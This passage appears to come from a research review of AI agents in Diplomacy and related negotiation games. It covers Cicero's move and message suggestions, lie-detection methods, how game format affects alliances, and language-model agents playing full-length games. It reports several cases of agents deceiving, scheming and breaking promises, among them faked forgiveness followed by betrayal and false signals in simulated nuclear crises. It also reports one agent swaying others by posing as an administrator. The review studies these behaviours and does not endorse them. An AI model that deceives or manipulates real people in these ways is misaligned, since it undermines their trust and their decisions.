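People tended to gain slightly more centres on turns when they saw suggested moves, and the most when they saw both moves and messages. Suggested messages alone were associated with slightly worse results. Because the suggestions were assigned at random, these results are stronger causal evidence than a comparison between Cicero and human players. They suggest that Cicero's messages may be useful alongside its own plans but not when a player uses them with a different plan.

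However, novices accepted only 6.3% of the suggested messages and experienced players 3.4%, while novices accepted almost a third of the suggested moves. The experiment therefore mostly measures the effect of reading Cicero's messages, not of sending them, although some players sent reworded versions.

One example shows why players might prefer to write their own messages. A player controlling Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. When Russia complained about the attack, Cicero's suggested replies included the excuse "I thought you were lying". The player ignored the suggestions and asked Turkey to support the unit in Warsaw. Turkey agreed, and Italy kept the city.

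Gu and colleagues also report that the system sometimes recommended attacking a country that the player had expressed interest in working with. They suspect that it favoured the moves Cicero would make, which made it less useful to people willing to give something up for a partnership. In a survey, players found its suggestions helpful overall but short-sighted in complicated positions where allies had to work together.

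Cicero also won eight of these 12 games. If the 41 human players each filled one seat, Cicero held just over half the seats and would have won about six games by chance. Eight wins is too close to six to add much evidence of its skill, especially because many of its opponents were receiving its advice.

The second follow-up used Cicero to judge other people's promises. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, tried to detect offers that were too good to be true. They combined the text of each message with three quantities from Cicero's value function:

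$$\text{bait} = u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(a_i, \hat a_j)$$

$$\text{switch} = u_i(\hat a_i, \hat a_j) - u_i(\hat a_i, a_j)$$

$$\text{edge} = u_j(\hat a_i, a_j) - u_j(a_i, a_j)$$

Here player *j* makes an offer to player *i*, and *u* is a player's expected score. Moves with hats are the ones in the offer, and moves without hats are what the players would otherwise do. Suppose England offers to support France into Belgium but might sail into the Channel instead. The bait is what France gains by accepting if England is honest. The switch is what France loses if it attacks Belgium and England sails into the Channel. The edge is what England gains by sailing there after France has accepted the offer.

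In a test on 1,000 messages from human games, including 80 lies, the new method caught 19 lies and wrongly accused one honest player. A language model given the text, the board and Cicero's predicted moves caught more than half the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages. On Meta's larger collection of games, human reviewers compared promises with orders and found that 73% of the new method's accusations were correct.

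This detector is much more precise than the one from the 24-game study, but it misses much the same kinds of lies. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposed move that the program could extract. It would probably also miss the non-aggression pact that Cicero broke with Russia in the example from *AI Deception*, since a promise not to attack doesn't name an order. The three quantities compare moves on a single turn, so they can't show whether a player has spent three years winning a neighbour's trust in order to betray it.

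Neither follow-up tracked how long Cicero's alliances lasted. The University of Maryland's page for the later project lists no Diplomacy papers after 2025, and the 2026 account by Dharna and colleagues adds Zijlstra's recollections but no new games. But Wongkamjan's CV lists unfinished work on AI negotiators that uses hindsight credit assignment, a method for estimating how much an earlier action contributed to a later result. In Diplomacy, it might let an agent learn that a promise kept in 1902 helped it win support in 1905.

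## What do longer human games contain that blitz leaves out?

Longer games give people time to compare what their neighbours tell them, and many have no fixed last turn when a betrayal is safe. When players use their real names, they can also remember how an opponent behaved in an earlier game. Cicero's league had short turns, a known final year and hidden names, but the people in it still had the usual reasons to help or attack each other.

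### How the formats compare

Five minutes a turn is short for a game with messages, even among webDiplomacy's live games. When gnuvag (2020, *Live game settings*) asked on the site's forum what was normal, another user answered that live games usually allowed five minutes a turn without messages and seven or ten with them. By that account, Cicero's opponents had to negotiate at a pace usual for games without messages.

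Face-to-face tournaments are slower than blitz. NADF's *World DipCon @ Whipping 2025 Rules* (2025), which governed that year's world championship in San Francisco, allowed 15 minutes of negotiation a turn until the end of 1903, 12 minutes from 1904 to 1907, and 10 minutes after that. Players then had two silent minutes to write their orders, whereas the blitz players had to write theirs while still negotiating.

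Online games can be slower still. The Online Diplomacy Championship, a tournament for players from different Diplomacy sites, allows 36 hours a turn.

| | Cicero's league | World championship, 2025 | Online Diplomacy Championship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation per turn | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, falling to 10 | Up to 36 hours |
| Negotiation over 16 turns | 80 minutes | 206 minutes | Up to 24 days |
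| Usual length of a game | Under 2 hours | 4 to 12 hours for face-to-face games in general | Weeks or months |
| End of the game | After 1908 | Open in rounds 1–3, at a secret time in round 4 | A win or an agreed draw |
| Opponents' identities | Hidden | Visible | Hidden |

The 24 days leave out retreats, builds and pauses, and each player may pause a game for up to a week. On some sites a turn can also end early, as on Playdiplomacy, where it ends once everyone has finalised their orders, according to the site's *Quick Start*. But Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) found in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* that turns lasted nine days on average in the online games they studied. At that rate, sixteen turns take almost five months.

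Suppose Germany tells England that France is about to sail into the Channel. In a five-minute turn, England can ask France about it and then has to decide whom to believe. With 36 hours, England can also ask Germany how it knows, find out what France has been telling Italy, and reread France's promises from last year. But France and Italy also have more time to agree on a story, so slow games allow more elaborate lies as well as better checks on them.

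More time doesn't necessarily mean more messages. The 249 slow games that Niculae and colleagues collected contain 145,000 messages, or about 580 a game. Cicero alone sent and received 292 in an average blitz game, and if the other players wrote at the same rate, the whole table exchanged about 1,000. The slow games differ in what each message contains. More than half of their messages with at least one full sentence had five or more sentences, which is enough room to make an offer, give reasons for it and explain what should happen next year.

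### When does a stab pay?

The end of the game affects how long it makes sense to keep an ally. Suppose France and England are allies, and each turn of the alliance is worth half a supply centre to each. Stabbing England would gain France three centres at once but end the alliance for good. Six more turns of cooperation are also worth three centres, so France does better by stabbing if it expects fewer than six.

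In a sixteen-turn game with a known end, France does equally well whether or not it stabs on turn 10, with six turns left. From turn 11 (spring 1906), it does better by stabbing.

If England faces the same numbers, it can work this out too. Once England expects a stab on turn 11, it can count on cooperation only through turn 10, so it should stab from turn 5. If France foresees that, it can expect the alliance to last only through turn 4, so it should stab on turn 1. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. Players who follow it through never form the alliance, although both would have gained from keeping it for years.

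Now suppose that nobody knows when the game will end, and that after every turn there is a probability *p* of another one. The expected number of further turns is p/(1 − p), so France should keep the alliance if

$$0.5 \times \frac{p}{1-p} \geq 3$$

This requires *p* to be at least 6/7, or about 86%. At 90%, France can expect nine more turns with England, worth 4.5 centres. At 80%, it can expect only four, worth two centres, and should stab. As long as *p* stays high, the players have no final turn to reason backwards from.

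For the final round of the 2025 world championship, the directors chose an end time between 1:30 and 3:30 in the afternoon and kept it secret. If a game was still going at that time, the centre counts from the last completed fall turn decided the scores, unless the players had already begun to resolve another fall turn.

NADF's scoring system would make a last-minute stab tempting. Survivors earned 10 points per centre plus a bonus for their rank, and a sole leader received 5 more points for each centre of its lead. With five players on 10, 9, 8, 5 and 2 centres, the player in second place scored 145. Taking two centres from the leader on the last turn would raise that score to 191.

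Keeping the end time secret makes it hard to time a stab so that the victim can't respond. It does less to protect alliances, because everyone knew the end was near. If eight turns fit into those two hours and each is equally likely to be the last, players on the first turn can expect 3.5 more on average. In the example with France and England, those turns would be worth 1.75 centres, so a stab that gains three would already be better than keeping the alliance.

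Games that continue until someone wins or the survivors agree to a draw are closer to the case where *p* stays steady. Their scoring may also make small betrayals less attractive. In the Online Diplomacy Championship, players who draw split 420 points equally, and each gets one more point per centre. A player with ten centres in a three-way draw scores 150, and taking two centres from an ally just before the draw would add only two points. In the earlier example of a final position, the same theft gained France almost 15 percentage points under Cicero's sum-of-squares scoring.

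A big betrayal can be worth far more in the online championship, where a solo win earns 420 points plus the winner's centres. A player may therefore protect an ally for months, then stab them when the attack would secure an eighteenth centre and win the game. Players in Cicero's league had only eight game years to reach eighteen centres.

### What happens when people know the end?

People cooperate more than backward induction predicts. Most experiments on this use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker (1986) had people play a series of ten-round games. Experienced players typically cooperated for most of a game and betrayed each other near the end.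 As they played more games, they began to betray each other earlier.

This behaviour can be rational. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues showed that even a small chance of facing someone who returns cooperation can make it worthwhile to cooperate until late in the game. A selfish player gains by acting like such a person, because an early betrayal would reveal that they are selfish. In Diplomacy, a player who has promised an alliance until 1908 has a similar reason to look sincere in 1903.

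In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Pedro Dal Bó (2005) found that people cooperated more when a game could end after any round than when it had a fixed number of rounds, even though the expected length was the same.

These experiments suggest that the fixed end of Cicero's games mattered most in the last two or three game years. An alliance from 1901 to 1904 is still good evidence of cooperation, but a stab in 1908 is weak evidence of how loyal the player would have been in an open-ended game. The human players faced the same fixed end, so they are the right comparison for any late betrayal by Cicero. Cicero's value function took the year into account, so it could learn that players can attack more freely as the end approaches.

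Diplomacy differs from these experiments in ways that could make alliances weaker or stronger. A stab may leave the victim with too few units to retaliate, and the reward for betrayal changes as the units move. But other players can see an attack on the board and help the victim. A two-player experiment can't show which effect is larger.

### What does anonymity remove?

Even with names hidden, players can remember what France did earlier in the same game. But the 18 people who played at least five of Cicero's league games could not use what they had learned about Cicero in one game when they played the next.

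In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (2009), John Duffy and Jack Ochs found that people playing repeated prisoner's dilemma games learned to cooperate when they kept the same partner but not when they had a new, anonymous partner each round. Cicero's league falls between these two conditions, because players faced the same six opponents throughout a game and then lost track of them.

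Players in many long games have no lasting reputation either. The Online Diplomacy Championship, for example, hides players' names even though its games last for weeks.

Even when names are visible, webDiplomacy restricts how people can use them. Players who know each other outside the site may play together only in private games, and only if everyone has been told about the connection. The rules also forbid entering a game already intending to ally with or attack someone from an earlier one. A player who was betrayed in one game can reasonably be wary of the same person in a later game, but may not join that game to take revenge.

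webDiplomacy's public ratings don't fill the gap. Its skill rating is based on players' results and the strength of their opponents. A separate reliability rating measures whether they meet deadlines, so someone who breaks every promise but always submits orders on time can have an excellent one.

Reputation probably matters most in face-to-face play. The 2025 championship had up to four rounds over one weekend, so a player betrayed on Friday could face the same person again on Sunday. The World Diplomacy Convention invited people to its 2026 event near Athens partly to "see long time friends". Some of these players have known each other for years and may know who keeps an alliance and who usually breaks one in the game year 1905.

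That knowledge doesn't always count against a traitor. The 2025 rules included a possible award for the best stab, and good players expect their allies to turn on them eventually. A reputation for stabbing only when it wins the game may be less damaging than one for stabbing over a single centre. An AI would have to judge this difference to protect its reputation in such a community, and Cicero's league didn't test whether it could.

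### Friendships that lasted for months

The slow games collected by Niculae and colleagues let researchers follow the same two players from turn to turn. The team mainly wanted to know whether messages between friends contain signs of a coming betrayal. In one exchange, Germany suggested a joint campaign to Austria, its ally for most of the game. Austria thanked it warmly, called the plan perfect, and invaded Germany immediately afterwards.

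The researchers identified friendships from the players' orders. A friendship required at least two consecutive acts of support, with each player helping the other, over at least three turns. No more than five turns could pass between friendly acts. A betrayal was a friendship that ended with at least two hostile acts, such as an invasion or support for the other player's enemy. The researchers didn't count two units moving into the same empty region as hostile, since allies sometimes do this to keep it empty.

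Friendships with a longer history were more stable. A friendship had a 35% chance of ending after two turns of mutual help, compared with 23% after ten turns or more. Pairs with little reason to stay together tend to split up early, so the friendships that reach ten turns may have been stronger from the start. The difference therefore doesn't prove that time builds trust. Enemies seldom reconciled, with a 7% chance after two turns of conflict and a 5% chance after more than ten.

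To look for warning signs, Niculae and colleagues matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length that had begun at a similar point in the game. They examined only messages sent while both players still appeared friendly. Future betrayers wrote more positively than players in the lasting friendships, and used fewer words about future plans, such as "next" and "thereafter", than their victims did. Players in friendships that ended in betrayal also tended to send each other unequal numbers of messages.

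These signs were weak. A program that used them correctly classified 57% of turns as belonging to a doomed or a lasting friendship, compared with 52% for always choosing the more common answer. A second program predicted which turn came just before the last friendly act, using only friendships of at least four turns. It performed better than chance but made many mistakes, although 39% of its false alarms came within two turns of that act.

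The second analysis found that as the betrayal approached, betrayers became less polite, while their victims became more polite and made more requests. A victim's growing use of planning words was also a warning sign. The researchers suggest that making plans may put pressure on a friendship. It is also possible that victims sensed their ally drifting away and tried harder to preserve the alliance.

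Niculae and colleagues report that victims did no better than chance at foreseeing betrayal, but this follows from how they chose the cases. A player who foresaw a betrayal would normally have stopped helping or attacked first, and so would not have been counted as a victim. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how often people detect a planned betrayal in time. The study also leaves out allies who respect a border for years without supporting each other's units.

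The most important limitation for blitz is that the messages are short. The program looked for planning and arguments and counted sentences, and a line such as "Support me into Belgium?" gives it little to measure. But the definition of a friendship uses only orders, so it would work just as well for the league. By that definition, a ten-turn friendship takes five game years and would fit easily into one of Cicero's games.

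### Lies that players marked themselves

Orders can show that France attacked England, but not whether France was lying when it promised peace. To study this, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recruited people from the Diplomacy community to play 12 long-running online games for *It Takes Two to Lie*. As they played, the sender recorded whether a message was meant to be truthful, and the recipient recorded whether it seemed truthful.

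Together, the labels separate four cases: a truth the recipient believes, a truth the recipient doubts, a lie the recipient believes, and a lie the recipient catches. Doubted truths matter for an alliance because an honest partner is of little help if its ally doesn't believe it. In that case, the orders alone would show only that the two players failed to cooperate.

The collection contains 17,289 messages, an average of about 1,440 a game. Senders marked roughly 5% of them as lies, compared with 2.0% of messages between humans in the later games with ten-minute turns. People may lie more when they have time to plan, but players in the later games could also lie to copies of Cicero, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of turn length.

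Peskov and colleagues trained a program to detect lies from a message's text, the earlier conversation and the balance of power between the two players. It did nearly as well as the human recipients, who missed most of the lies. Citing this study and others, Wongkamjan and colleagues write that typical players struggle to recognise deceptive offers, but skilled players learn to notice when one sounds too good to be true.

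The small share of lies doesn't rule out long-term deception. A player who plans to betray Italy in 1906 may send it honest messages for five years, keep every promise, and then lie once. A count of lies would make that player look almost perfectly honest, even though the earlier truths made the lie believable. To recognise such a plan, researchers would need to know when the player formed it, but the labels record only whether each message was meant to be true at the time.

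Other reasons for caution are that players have different ideas of what counts as a lie, and that having to label every message may make them think more about honesty than usual. Twelve games is also a small sample for measuring how often alliances survive, even though the games contain thousands of messages.

### Does a deadline change how people negotiate?

Research on other kinds of negotiation suggests that time pressure makes people quicker to agree but less likely to find the best agreement. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people under high time pressure made more concessions and were more likely to reach a deal. Time pressure affected their strategy more when the negotiation was simple or the deadline was near, and less when the other side would not compromise.

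In *Time Pressure and Closing of the Mind in Negotiation*, Carsten De Dreu (2003) found that hurried negotiators relied more on stereotypes about the other side. They were also slower to give up the mistaken belief that one person's gain must be the other's loss, so they missed deals that would have been better for both.

In Diplomacy, England might offer to support France into Belgium in return for French support into Norway. Players can easily find that bargain in five minutes. They need longer to discover that France cares more about a secure Channel than about Belgium, and that England would happily leave the Channel alone if it could count on French help against Russia in 1904. If hurried players tend to settle for one-turn bargains like the first, blitz is an easier test than a slow game for an agent that is good at making them.

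Peter Carnevale and Edward Lawler (1986), in *Time Pressure and the Development of Integrative Agreements in Bilateral Negotiations*, found that time pressure harmed negotiators who were concerned only with their own results, but those told to care about both sides reached good agreements either way. Allies in Diplomacy have a bit of both attitudes, since they want to do well together and may also want to win alone.

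This research applies only partly to Diplomacy. The experiments mostly involved two people negotiating a single deal, which then took effect. A Diplomacy player can have up to six negotiations at once, and a partner can agree to everything and then order something else. When time runs out, the units still move, so a player may lose little by failing to agree. Time pressure could therefore lead Diplomacy players to make more promises without cooperating more.

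People in a slow game may also spend very little of a 36-hour turn on Diplomacy. The useful comparison is how much thought they give each decision, and turn length doesn't measure that. None of these experiments varied turn length in Diplomacy itself. The ten-minute games with Cicero came closest, but too much else changed at the same time.

### Why blitz still counts as evidence

Cicero's league played the same game as slower leagues, only with faster turns. The map, the units and the need for support were the same, and a successful stab did as much damage to its victim. A French player who wanted Belgium in 1901 still had to persuade England to help, and could still lose Brest by trusting the wrong person.

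Eight game years are also enough for alliances to form and break. Niculae and colleagues needed only three turns to identify an established friendship, and the league allowed sixteen. Among longer games, Playdiplomacy lets players propose a draw from 1905, and the 2025 world championship allowed it from spring 1906, which suggests that much can happen by the middle of the decade. By the end of 1908, most players have had to choose between staying with an ally and attacking one.

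The league's restrictions are also common in other human games. Many European tournaments stop after a set game year, some in 1909 or 1911, only slightly later than Cicero's games. Online players often hide their names. Rejecting Cicero's results as evidence about alliances because of these features would mean rejecting much of competitive human Diplomacy too.

This defence works best for claims about alliances within a game. If the records showed Cicero and Italy supporting each other from 1901 to 1906 while both passed up good chances to attack, that would be an alliance by the standard researchers apply to humans, even with a five-minute clock. It would still be unclear whether Cicero's messages had helped to sustain the alliance, since Italy might have found it profitable and had no time to look for a better one.

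The defence is weaker for claims about long-term persuasion. In a game with nine-day turns, Italy could spend a week considering why Cicero wanted the Italian fleet out of the Ionian Sea, ask Turkey what it had heard, and return with objections. Cicero would then have to give an explanation consistent with months of earlier messages, most of which would no longer be in its input.

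## What do language-model agents show in longer games?

Agents that play each other don't need a five-minute limit on each turn, and researchers can run thousands of their games. Some of these games last several times as long as Cicero's, and the newer agents keep notes on which players helped or attacked them. The games are good evidence of how agents treat one another over a long game, but much weaker evidence of how people would respond to the agents.

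### Agents that punish broken agreements

The oldest and most careful work on this uses agents without language. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) took agents trained for no-press Diplomacy and let pairs of them make contracts that covered only the next turn. In one version, a contract was a promise of peace, so neither side could attack the other or help anyone else do so. In another, it listed every order both players would give.

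To find a good contract, an agent simulates the next turn under different contracts and compares each player's chance of winning with and without them. It looks for one that benefits both players, since the other player can refuse. When contracts were binding, agents that could agree on full sets of orders won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that couldn't communicate. Peace contracts gave an advantage of up to 56%.

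The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. These "deviators" agreed to a deal, assumed their partner would keep it, and chose the orders that were best for themselves. The more sophisticated deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

Sanctioning agents reduced that advantage. Suppose England breaks a peace contract with France. For the rest of the game, a sanctioning France chooses the orders with the highest value of

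$$V_F - \alpha V_E$$

where V_F and V_E are the two players' chances of winning and α sets how much France cares about hurting England. The researchers used α = 1. If one set of orders gives France a 20% chance and England 15%, its value is 5 points. Another set that gives France 18% and England 8% is worth 10, so France chooses it and gives up 2 points of its own to cost England 7. When most players behaved like this, deviators won less often than they did.

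Finally, the researchers tuned a deviator to decide when to break its first contract. It waited until the immediate gain was large and the other players were too weak to retaliate much. Against six sanctioning agents, this deviator kept 99.8% of its peace contracts. In the games where it broke one, the first break came on turn 82 of 101, on average. It won 53% of those games, but across all games it won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents.

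This agent would look almost perfectly loyal if we only counted the promises it kept, although it would betray any partner under the right conditions. Its long period of honesty also depended on there being enough time for the punishment to work. In Cicero's league, a player who broke a promise in fall 1908 couldn't be punished for it later in the game.

This is reputation in a narrow sense, because only the agent that was cheated retaliates. Germany would go on making contracts with England after England had cheated France. Kramár and colleagues also programmed their agents to punish. They found that agents free to learn might gradually stop punishing, because it also hurts the agent that does it. They suggest that playing several games against the same opponents could strengthen cooperation, but they didn't test this.

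### Language models in full-length Diplomacy

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced a harness that lets ordinary language models play full-press games without special training. The harness describes the board in text, passes messages between the players and turns their replies into orders. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The games could run until 1925, allowing up to 50 negotiation turns, compared with 16 in the league.

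Each turn had only three rounds of messages, enough for an offer, an answer and one more reply. A typical conversation in Cicero's league was about as long, so these games are longer than blitz games but don't have longer negotiations.

The models could remember much more of the game, though. After negotiating, a model records in a private diary what it has agreed to, whether it intends to keep its word, and how it rates every other player on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. It consults this diary on later turns, so a promise from 1901 can still matter in 1910 if the model recorded it. Cicero, by contrast, had probably lost most of its 1901 messages by 1904. The diary also gives researchers a record of intentions, which they lack for the disputed Cicero games. However, this record is the model's own account and may not match what determines its orders.

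The main score adds up years survived, supply centres and a bonus for winning early, so it doesn't measure alliances. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, ahead of Moonshot's Kimi-K2 at 40.6. The weakest model scored 29.4.

The relationship ratings are more relevant. Other players generally rated their relationship with a model lower as its army grew, but they rated o3 higher than Kimi-K2 at the same army size. The researchers wondered whether these friendships held o3 back by making it reluctant to attack its allies. When they ran the games without messages, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the scores with messages are so uncertain that the true lead in those games could also have been 3 points.

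### Were the broken promises betrayals?

For four models, the researchers also checked whether France kept its promises, using eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises and another compared them with the orders that followed. These are the shares that France broke:

| Type of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 66% | 72% | 76% | 74% |
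| Joint attack | 60% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| Defence or non-aggression | 19% | 49% | 29% | 34% |
| Neutrality | 10% | 30% | 23% | 25% |

*Democratizing Diplomacy* takes the pattern as a sign that models understand which promises would limit their freedom, but a simpler explanation could account for much of it. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and with simple instructions Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay put almost 59% of the time. To support an ally's attack, a model has to write a valid order that names the ally's unit and its destination. The harness lists the legal moves for a model's own units, but the model has to work out how to support anyone else's. Between 6% and 14% of all orders were invalid, so some of the broken promises of support were probably mistakes.

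The judging was also imperfect. In a check of 50 messages, the judges gave the same answer 84% of the time, and they had instructions to treat phrases such as "let's" as possible promises. The percentages above can't be compared with Cicero's rate of 0.76% in the ten-minute games, because that was a share of all messages, most of which contained no promise.

The second judge looked only at orders from the same turn, so it could miss a slower betrayal. In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war in fall 1906 unless Italy pulled back two armies. Italy did everything France asked, but France invaded three turns later, in spring 1908. The quoted diary entry explains why the attack on Rome was a good move, but it doesn't show that France was planning the attack when it made the threat.

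The same project began with public matches between models, which the technology publication Every streamed online. Every described o3 scheming against other models and Claude often choosing peace over victory. On Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page, the makers wrote that Claude 4 Opus "refused to betray anyone", even when it was losing, but they didn't say how many games they based this on. *Democratizing Diplomacy* offers a little support for this claim, since Claude 4 Opus was the only model that didn't come to see the other players as enemies as it gained centres.

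The instructions also made a large difference. More aggressive prompts raised Devstral-Small's record as France from three wins in ten games to nine. Every's *To Improve LLMs Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* reports that similar prompting turned the newer GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender". A model's loyalty in these games therefore depends partly on its instructions, and even the basic prompt told players to expand aggressively.

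### People against newer models

The best recent study of language models negotiating with people, *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), uses a simplified four-player version of Risk rather than Diplomacy. Each player has a secret goal of conquering two of the map's four regions and can see only their own territories and adjacent ones. On each turn, a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages and can place troops on another player's territory to help them. The game pauses while two players talk, so nobody negotiates against a clock.

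Forty students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, played 82 games, each against three AI agents. The agents used six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and could reread their own conversations. The researchers then ran games from the same starting positions with an agent in the human's place. People won 41.5% of their games, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro (44.6%) and well above the average agent (22.0%).

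The games lasted only about seven rounds, giving each player fewer turns than in Cicero's league, but they are still useful because the researchers measured how often players kept their promises and tested the effect of talking. People kept 65.4% of their agreements and the average agent kept 70.2%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7%, was clearly more reliable than people, although the paper's abstract calls humans "significantly less reliable partners".

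Gemini 3.1 Pro also misled its partners more often than the average agent. Another model, using the agents' private reasoning as part of the evidence, classified 31.2% of Gemini's negotiations as deceptive, compared with an average of 20.2%. So an agent can keep more of its promises and still deceive its partners more often, for example by hiding a goal that conflicts with theirs.

To find out what the agents gained from negotiating, the researchers changed one agent at a time over 162 starting positions:

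| Change to the agent | Games won | Agreements kept | Deceptive negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% | 21.1% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | – | – |
| Told to keep one partner | 16.7% | 77.0% | 7.4% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% | 83.0% |

An agent that couldn't talk won little more than half as often as one that could. Cicero's games with people didn't include this comparison, and its 180 games against itself showed no clear benefit from messages. The benefit is clear here, at least against other language models in a game designed around negotiation.

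The games in which agents were told to keep one partner come closest to testing a long alliance. Those agents lied less and kept more of their agreements, but they may also have won less often, though that difference could be due to chance. They were told to return to the same partner every turn "regardless of circumstances", which is more rigid than most human alliances, since a good ally in Diplomacy recognizes when the partnership has stopped being useful.

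O'Neill and colleagues also describe a game in which one agent, Yellow, seems to have used an alliance for a distant goal. After Blue betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue on turn 7 and renewed their alliance on turn 14. It then used Blue's support until it betrayed Blue and won on turn 17. Yellow's private reasoning shows that the forgiveness was false. No published Cicero game has comparable evidence. But this is one example that the researchers chose, and they didn't count how often agents did anything similar or measure how long alliances lasted.

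### What agent-only games leave out

Without human players, researchers can repeat a game enough times that chance has little effect on the results. Kramár and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each mixture of agents in their main comparisons, while Cicero's league had 40 games in total. Repetition also lets them change one thing at a time, such as whether a player can send messages.

But adding more agents doesn't make a sample more representative of people. Language models share habits that make some alliances unusually easy. In the Berkeley games, agents reached a deal in 94.0% of their negotiations, compared with 73.5% for people. Agents also promised troops to their partners about six times as often per deal as people did. An agent among such partners will find plenty of allies, and it can also exploit them. When the researchers simply told an agent to demand better terms, it won 30.9%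 of its games.

Some of these habits would be rare in people. In another experiment with the Diplomacy harness, every other player considered Turkey an enemy, and Turkey had one turn to change their minds. Copies of Mistral-Small played all the others. Lying to them improved a relationship 11% of the time, while pretending to issue a command from an administrator worked 31% of the time. Human players would presumably not take such a message seriously. The test counted only changes in the ratings, so it doesn't show whether anyone went on to help Turkey.

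Cicero's simulated games had a similar problem, because the agents that imitated people treated frequent messages as a sign of friendship. When all the opponents come from the same model, much of an agent's apparent skill can be due to their weaknesses.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) collected 3,604 games between language models about a dispute over Greenland, with 108,120 recorded actions, but it had no human players to compare the models with. Its discussion of limitations recommends asking people to play the same game.

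Li and colleagues compared small language models with people, but only one message at a time. They took 1,000 moments from human Diplomacy games and had the models reply to the last message. The models differed from people most persistently in how they reassured a partner and shared personal thoughts, even after training on messages from successful human players. Reassurance probably matters in a long alliance, but nobody answered the models' replies or gave orders because of them, so the experiment can't show whether the difference would make a model lose allies.

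### How do these agents compare with Cicero?

Cicero is still the better-tested agent for coordination within one turn. It planned its orders with a search algorithm and averaged about twice its human opponents' score in the 2022 league. The language models in the harness had no such planner, and many struggled to write a valid support order. Their messages may well be more sensible than Cicero's, but nobody has tested them and Cicero against the same human opponents.

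The newer agents have a design advantage in long alliances because they can keep a record of old promises and grudges and write down a plan for 1905 in 1902. Researchers could use the harness's ratings to measure how long two players call each other allies, and check this against their orders. *Democratizing Diplomacy* reports average ratings but not how long alliances lasted, so we don't know whether the extra memory makes them last longer.

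More memory may not help. *The Memory Curse* (2026) studied language models in repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma and found that a longer history often made them less cooperative, although some models used it to sustain cooperation. A larger input might therefore have made Cicero better at remembering promises but quicker to give up on people who had broken one.

Studies of language models have begun to test the effects of reputation between games, which Cicero's league ruled out. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents negotiate repeatedly in a group where one party secretly prefers that no agreement is reached. After each game, they assess how far to trust the others, and they use those assessments in the next. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) has agents with lasting memory play repeated games of Avalon, in which some players hide which side they are on.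 These experiments can show how agents treat a former traitor, but not whether a person would trust that agent again.

Carrying lessons from one game to the next can also make agents play worse. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes experiments with Mafia, another game of hidden roles. Groups of agents that inherited sixty generations of their own strategy notes scored worse than groups with no notes.

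Each game in the Diplomacy harness is independent, but o3 still bargained over future games. Playing as Russia, o3 had nearly destroyed Turkey, played by Kimi-K2, and asked Turkey to disband its last fleet. In return, o3 promised that Turkey would be "not pestered in any future games". Kimi-K2 accepted. Neither model could carry the promise into another game, so the models were probably imitating how people bargain when they expect to meet again.

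Most of the evidence on full-length Diplomacy comes from models released by mid-2025. Researchers have tested newer models in other settings. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash signalled intentions they didn't mean to follow in simulated nuclear crises. In *Age of LLM* (2026), GPT-5.5 was undefeated in a strategy game with free messages, but it played only seven matches. That game has two players, so it can't test whether a model would keep an ally when a third player offered it something better.

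There appears to be no published study of a current language model playing full-length Diplomacy with people. The Berkeley games come closest, with one human player in each game and about seven turns to make and betray an ally.
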